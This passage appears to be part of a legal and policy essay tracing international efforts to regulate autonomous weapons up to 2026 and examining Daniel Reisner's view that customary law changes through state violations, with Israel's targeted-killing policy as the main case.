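The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blames this rule for ten years without a substantive outcome, and accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of exploiting it. The talks did produce eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, which affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

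In 2023 the CCW's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

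The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was the chance to turn this into treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The members promised to develop new rules within two years but left open whether these would be binding. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead, as the conference's president explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Campaigners called the result watered down.

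No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. Its disarmament committee passed a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted in favour. Computer Weekly reports that Israel abstained and that Russia and India were among the five against.

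In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. That resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, including those outside the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 the vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been large and steady, but it has not changed the position of the states whose consent the CCW needs.

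Anderson and colleagues said that formal talks begun too early tend to lock governments into rigid positions, and they expected that some states would not join a ban. Two of the three governments that The Jerusalem Post names as opponents are the ones Reisner and Waxman had served. The prediction came true partly because those governments shared the authors' view, so it is weak evidence that the view was right.

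The demand for a complete ban has also softened. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It would allow the rest, with limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and their use near civilians. The committee's president was still calling for a binding instrument in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Review Conference's president likewise expects the new talks to separate weapons that the law forbids from those that states can regulate.

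The Red Cross scheme is closer to the 2014 paper than to Human Rights Watch's original proposal. Under it, an autonomous weapon that attacks warships in an otherwise empty sea could be lawful, as the authors wanted. The remaining disagreement is mainly about weapons that target people and unpredictable ones. The authors would judge both by their performance, while the Red Cross would forbid them.

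### Which of the proposed rules exist?

There is still no international instrument of the kind the authors had in mind. The closest are the 2019 guiding principles and a non-binding political declaration on military AI and autonomy that the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not. No expert manual on autonomous weapons with the government backing the authors wanted is known to exist.

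Some countries have national rules. The United States reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023. It still requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a human to approve every target. The remaining level of the authors' scheme covers developers and armed forces. There is no sign of common international standards for them, although individual companies and armies presumably have their own procedures.

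The Jerusalem Post reports alarm at the growing use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes a similar spread, particularly of drones. Such reports use the term loosely, and many of these drones may have a human who pilots them or approves the target, so it is unclear how many weapons now choose and attack targets entirely by themselves. The authors had hoped the rules would be settled before wide deployment, but if these reports are even roughly right, that chance has mostly gone.

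Their preferred method has not been tried much either. In 2025 the General Assembly voted on a separate resolution about military AI, which provided for a three-day meeting in 2026 where states could exchange views, close to the informal discussion that the paper recommends. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before but voted against this one, along with Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation objected that it might lead towards global governance of the technology.

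## Did Reisner think the law of war changes when states break it?

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman expected the rules for autonomous weapons to develop from what states do. Five years earlier, shortly after the Gaza war of 2008–09, Reisner had told Feldman and Blau of Haaretz that "international law progresses through violations." He said that an act the law forbids today becomes permissible if enough countries do it, and that the world will accept whatever a state does for long enough.

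Reisner did think that states can change the law by breaking it. But his main example only partly supports the slogan, and in his own work he accepted limits that the slogan omits.

### Speed limits and a reactor

Reisner compared international law with domestic law. If domestic law developed the same way, he said, the speed limit would be 115 kilometres an hour and people would pay 4 per cent income tax. Drivers and taxpayers break the rules all the time, but a parliament makes those rules, so breaking them does not change them. States have no parliament above them. They make customary law through their own conduct, so a state that breaks a rule can also help to change it.

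The comparison leaves out the other requirement of custom, the belief that a practice is lawful. A driver doing 115 usually knows he is speeding and doesn't claim a right to. Even if drivers made traffic law as states make custom, ordinary speeding would not raise the limit. Some drivers would have to say openly that 115 was lawful, and the others would have to agree.

One of his two cases was Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The UN Security Council condemned it as a violation of international law. "Today everyone says it was preventive self-defense," Reisner told Feldman and Blau. This is an exaggeration. Many people were later glad that the reactor was gone, but being glad is different from accepting a legal right to bomb a country that is not about to attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to say whether a state may use force even against an imminent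 attack, because neither side in the case had raised the issue. States have never generally agreed on a right to strike before an attack is imminent.

The reactor case also falls under a different body of law, the rules on when a state may use force at all. Reisner's other case, Israel's open killing of suspected terrorists starting in 2000, is a better test of the law of armed conflict.

### From arresting suspects to killing them

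Reisner said in a June 2009 talk that until 2000, Israeli soldiers went into the West Bank and Gaza as policemen, to arrest suspects (printed in Amidror, Fletcher and colleagues, 2011, *Hamas, the Gaza War and Accountability, under International Law*). He had drafted their orders for years. The orders were called rules for the detention of suspects, and they allowed soldiers to shoot only in self-defence.

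The change began before the second intifada. In July 2000 Reisner was the prime minister's lawyer for the peace talks, and he thought Israel would probably go to war if the talks failed. He told The Jerusalem Post about an attack on Joseph's Tomb, a shrine in Nablus, in which Palestinian policemen fired at Israeli soldiers who did not know whether they could shoot back. Officials drafted new rules that would apply only once the chief of staff decided an armed conflict had broken out. The attorney general approved them, and the chief of staff, Shaul Mofaz, signed the order when the uprising began in full.

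Reisner justified the decision by the scale of the fighting, the organised militias and their use of military weapons such as mortars and machine guns. He added that attacks had killed or injured one Israeli in 800 over five years. That figure cannot have been a reason in 2000, since most of the five years were still to come. He admitted that the threshold Israel had crossed was "as yet undefined and undesignated".

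That threshold mattered a great deal because police may normally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, while an army at war may attack any member of the enemy's forces, even one who is asleep. Gabriella Blum, now a Harvard professor, explained the wartime rule in The Intercept's *Israel’s Gabriella Blum Helped Write the Laws of Drone Warfare* (2018). She worked on the new policy in Reisner's department.

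On 31 December 2000 Israeli snipers shot dead Thabet Thabet, a dentist and Fatah official in the West Bank town of Tulkarm. He had a reputation as a supporter of peace, though Israel later said he led an armed militia. Reisner told Feldman and Blau that before this, Israel could deny carrying out such killings. Now people accused the army of shooting a civilian in cold blood, and the chief of staff called Reisner's department.

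The lawyers answered with what Reisner called "a revolutionary opinion". They wrote that above a certain level of violence, fighting terrorism is like fighting a war, and the army may kill terrorists under strict rules. According to The Intercept, a target had to have a direct and active role in the fighting, which included the commander who ordered a suicide bombing but not the technician who built the bomb. The army also had to arrest the target instead if feasible, and make every effort to spare civilians. Reisner called the arrest rule "a total invention", since it sounds like police work and had no precedent in war. The opinion therefore allowed soldiers to do much more than police may, but less than soldiers may in an ordinary war.

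Israel called the situation an "armed conflict short of war". Pnina Sharvit Baruch, Reisner's deputy and later his successor, told The Intercept that Reisner had coined the phrase and that it had no legal meaning. Reisner also said that his department had developed the concept of an armed conflict between a state and a non-state group. That is an overstatement, because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 already had an article on conflicts with armed groups inside a country. Roy Schondorf, an Israeli justice ministry official whose talk appears in Amidror and colleagues, also lists earlier conflicts across borders, including Turkey's fighting in northern Iraq. What was new was that a state openly adopted a policy of killing particular people in territory it occupied.

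### How other governments and the court responded

Israel had trouble persuading anyone at first. Reisner explained the new approach to a committee investigating the violence, led by former US senator George Mitchell. By Reisner's account, the committee rejected it and told Israel to go back to law enforcement.

Mitchell's committee, officially the Sharm el-Sheikh Fact-Finding Committee, was more limited in its written criticism. It called Israel's description of the conflict "overly broad" because it covered so many kinds of incident. By the army's own figures, Palestinians had fired no shots in 73 per cent of the incidents in the first two months. The committee wanted Israel to drop the blanket label and distinguish terrorism from protests. It also wanted the army to resume automatic military police investigations when soldiers killed Palestinians in incidents that did not involve terrorism.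 Israel had suspended these on the ground that it was now in an armed conflict, so even people who were only throwing stones had lost a safeguard. On targeted killings, the committee set out each side's position without ruling on them. Mitchell may have gone further in person, since Sharvit Baruch remembers him saying that terrorists were criminals whom Israel could only arrest.

Washington changed its mind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Reisner told Feldman and Blau that this took "four months and four planes", and he was not sure that Israel could have developed its thesis on the same scale without the attacks. This admission weakens the claim he had just made that persistence was enough, since Washington changed its mind because it had been attacked and wanted similar powers. Persistence alone had not persuaded Britain either. Reisner recalled that in 2002 a British deputy defence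 minister still told him that terrorism was an internal matter and no business of the military.

The United States went on to use targeted killing extensively. The Intercept cites a count of at least 850 American targeted killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia by 2018. In 2010 the Justice Department quoted from the Israeli court case in a memo justifying the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and jihadist propagandist. When the US attorney general later defended such killings by arguing that the threat was imminent and capture was not feasible, Reisner joked about suing him for plagiarism.

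Reisner also said that opponents had challenged the opinion in Israel's High Court but that the court had endorsed it, which is about half right. In December 2006 the court ruled on a petition from the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, a human rights group. It held that international law does not forbid every targeted killing. But according to the International Commission of Jurists, it also held that suspected terrorists remain civilians, whom the army may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The government had argued that it could attack such people at any time because they were "unlawful combatants", but the court rejected this.

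The Intercept nonetheless reports that the court embraced the department's arguments. The two accounts are compatible because the department's own rules were stricter than the argument the government made in court. The judges kept the preference for arrest that Reisner had called an invention. They also required a committee to examine killings that harmed civilians, although its decisions remain secret.

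The reasoning in the judgment is awkward for Reisner's theory because the judges treated his best example of progress through violation as a case of interpretation. They took an existing rule, that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and worked out how it applied. They did not hold that Israel had changed the law by breaking it.

### When a breach can become a rule

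Reisner's general idea still has respectable support. Anthony D'Amato, an American legal scholar, argued in 1971 that a state's illegal act can be the start of a new legal rule. Customary law could hardly change otherwise, because some state has to depart from the old rule first. In 1945, for example, President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf beyond American territorial waters, although existing law gave the United States no clear right to them. Other coastal states made similar claims, and a treaty recognised the right in 1958.

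The first state to break a rule can hardly believe that its act is already lawful, so it is puzzling how the breach could help create a new rule. The usual answer is that the state can openly claim a new right, which becomes law if other states come to accept it. The International Court of Justice allowed for this in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, saying that a state's reliance on a new right or exception might help to change custom if other states shared the claim in principle.

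But the judges also required a settled practice and a belief that the practice is lawful, and they did not treat frequent violations as enough to undo a rule. They accepted that states often interfere in one another's affairs and still held that the law forbids it. They held that conduct that conflicts with a rule should generally count as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule.

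By this standard, killings that Israel denied could not have changed the law, no matter how many there were. The killings it acknowledged after 2000 could, because Israel made a legal claim that other governments could accept or reject. Reisner's work as a lawyer fits the doctrine of custom better than his remarks about it do.

Other states have accepted some parts of the claim more than others. Sharvit Baruch said in 2009 that few still disputed that a state could be in an armed conflict with a terrorist organisation. Fewer states had openly adopted targeted killing. Kristen Eichensehr wrote in the Yale Law Journal in 2007 that the United States was the only country besides Israel to do so, and two states are too few to establish a general practice. She also warned that other governments might exploit the Israeli court's looser standard.

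### Who gets to change the law?

Critics think Reisner's approach lets powerful states rewrite rules meant to protect people from them. George Bisharat quoted Reisner's remark about violations in an article on Mondoweiss (2013), while arguing that the International Criminal Court could investigate Israeli attacks. One was the 2002 bombing of a Gaza apartment building, which killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh and 14 other people, including his wife and seven children under 15.

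Orna Ben-Naftali, dean of an Israeli law school, made a broader version of the criticism in The Forward's *IDF Lawyers Now Coming Under Fire for Their Counsel During Gaza Conflict*. She said the army's lawyers interpreted the law so loosely that it risked becoming a tool of power rather than a limit on it. Reisner replied in the same article that the army cared more about the law than ever and that its lawyers were exceedingly cautious. Even if he was right, cautious lawyers can still apply a rule that is too permissive.

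The International Court of Justice had raised a similar worry in 1949, when Britain claimed a right to enter Albanian waters to collect evidence. The judges refused to recognise the right, partly because it would be "reserved for the most powerful States". Reisner's own experience supports their concern, because he made little progress until the strongest country in the world wanted the same thing. A lawyer for a weaker state could not have counted on that, even with an equally good argument.

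There is also evidence that exceptions grow after lawyers write them. *Israel's Dirty War* (International Relations and Security Network, 2008) describes a Haaretz report that, after the court's judgment, senior commanders had approved plans to kill militants whom the army could probably have arrested. Blum still thinks the original legal advice was right, but she told The Intercept that the exception had ended up "swallowing the rule". The petitioners counted about 300 militants and 150 civilians killed in the first five years.

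### What Reisner would not allow

Reisner told Feldman and Blau that he would permit what was clearly lawful, forbid what was clearly unlawful and try to defend the cases in between. "I do not stop at gray," he said. The grey cases included deporting people, demolishing houses and making a Palestinian knock on a neighbour's door when the army thought the house might be dangerous. Israel's High Court ruled the last of these unlawful in 2005, so repeating a practice with a lawyer's support did not always make it acceptable.

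Reisner did sometimes refuse. He once told a senior officer that going further would be illegal and that he would probably have to start legal proceedings against him. The officer gave up the plan. Reisner thought a lawyer should explain the legal limits and leave the commander responsible for choices within them. But he accepted that everyone who takes part in a decision, including the lawyer, is to some extent a partner in it.

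Soon after the Gaza war, Reisner took a stricter view than his old department on civilians who stay in a building after a warning. A senior officer there said that people who entered such a house were voluntary human shields, whom the army did not have to count as civilian casualties, and that others who returned to protect their own home were taking part in the fighting. Reisner thought that someone on the roof was still a civilian. An attack on the building might lawfully kill that person as collateral damage, but could not target them. Their death would therefore count in the proportionality test, and the attack would become unlawful if enough people were on the roof.

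Reisner did not think its enemies' violations allowed Israel to ignore the law. "We need to be who we are, not who they are," he told The Jerusalem Post in 2016. He also had a practical reason, since a country that complies can ask its critics what they would have done differently. In his June 2009 talk, he said Israel had to be "whiter than white" and complained that the army took six months to investigate allegations against its soldiers, by which time nobody believed the results.

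### From violations to shared standards

By 2016 Reisner did not think it realistic for Israel to lead a change in international law. He told The Jerusalem Post that others would subvert any idea it proposed. In 2009 he had boasted that Israel invented a thesis and pushed it until it became legitimate. The two views are compatible if proposing a new rule is harder than acting first and waiting for a powerful ally to join in. Even in 2009 he urged Israel to form a coalition of like-minded states, working through military officers and lawyers who had faced the same problems.

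He had seen what happened without such people at a UN conference in Paris on protecting cultural property in war, where he was the only military person among 300 or 400 people. The rest, he said, were museum curators, and they were discussing a ban on any damage to such property, even to save soldiers' lives. Western countries brought military lawyers to the next meeting, and Reisner helped to draft the new protocol but then, he said, "made sure we never signed it."

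The 2014 paper similarly puts practice before treaties and recommends that people with practical experience help write the rules. But any link between the paper and Reisner's earlier remarks is an inference. Anderson and Waxman had already argued for gradual change in a 2013 essay written without him, and every international lawyer learns that customary law develops from practice.

The paper also recommends a different kind of practice, in which states start from existing law and discuss their standards openly. For example, a government might field a weapon against incoming missiles and publish the rules for using it. In the practice Reisner described in his 2009 interview, a state does something that others consider illegal and defends it until they give in. It might send an autonomous weapon into a crowded city, insist that the resulting deaths were lawful and wait for other armies to do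 the same.

It may be hard to tell these apart at the time. In 2001 Israel told the Mitchell committee that its killings were within accepted legal principles, and its lawyers had set real limits on them. Governments that use autonomous weapons early will probably say much the same. States that disagree will need to object promptly, because under customary law, a long silence can count as acceptance.
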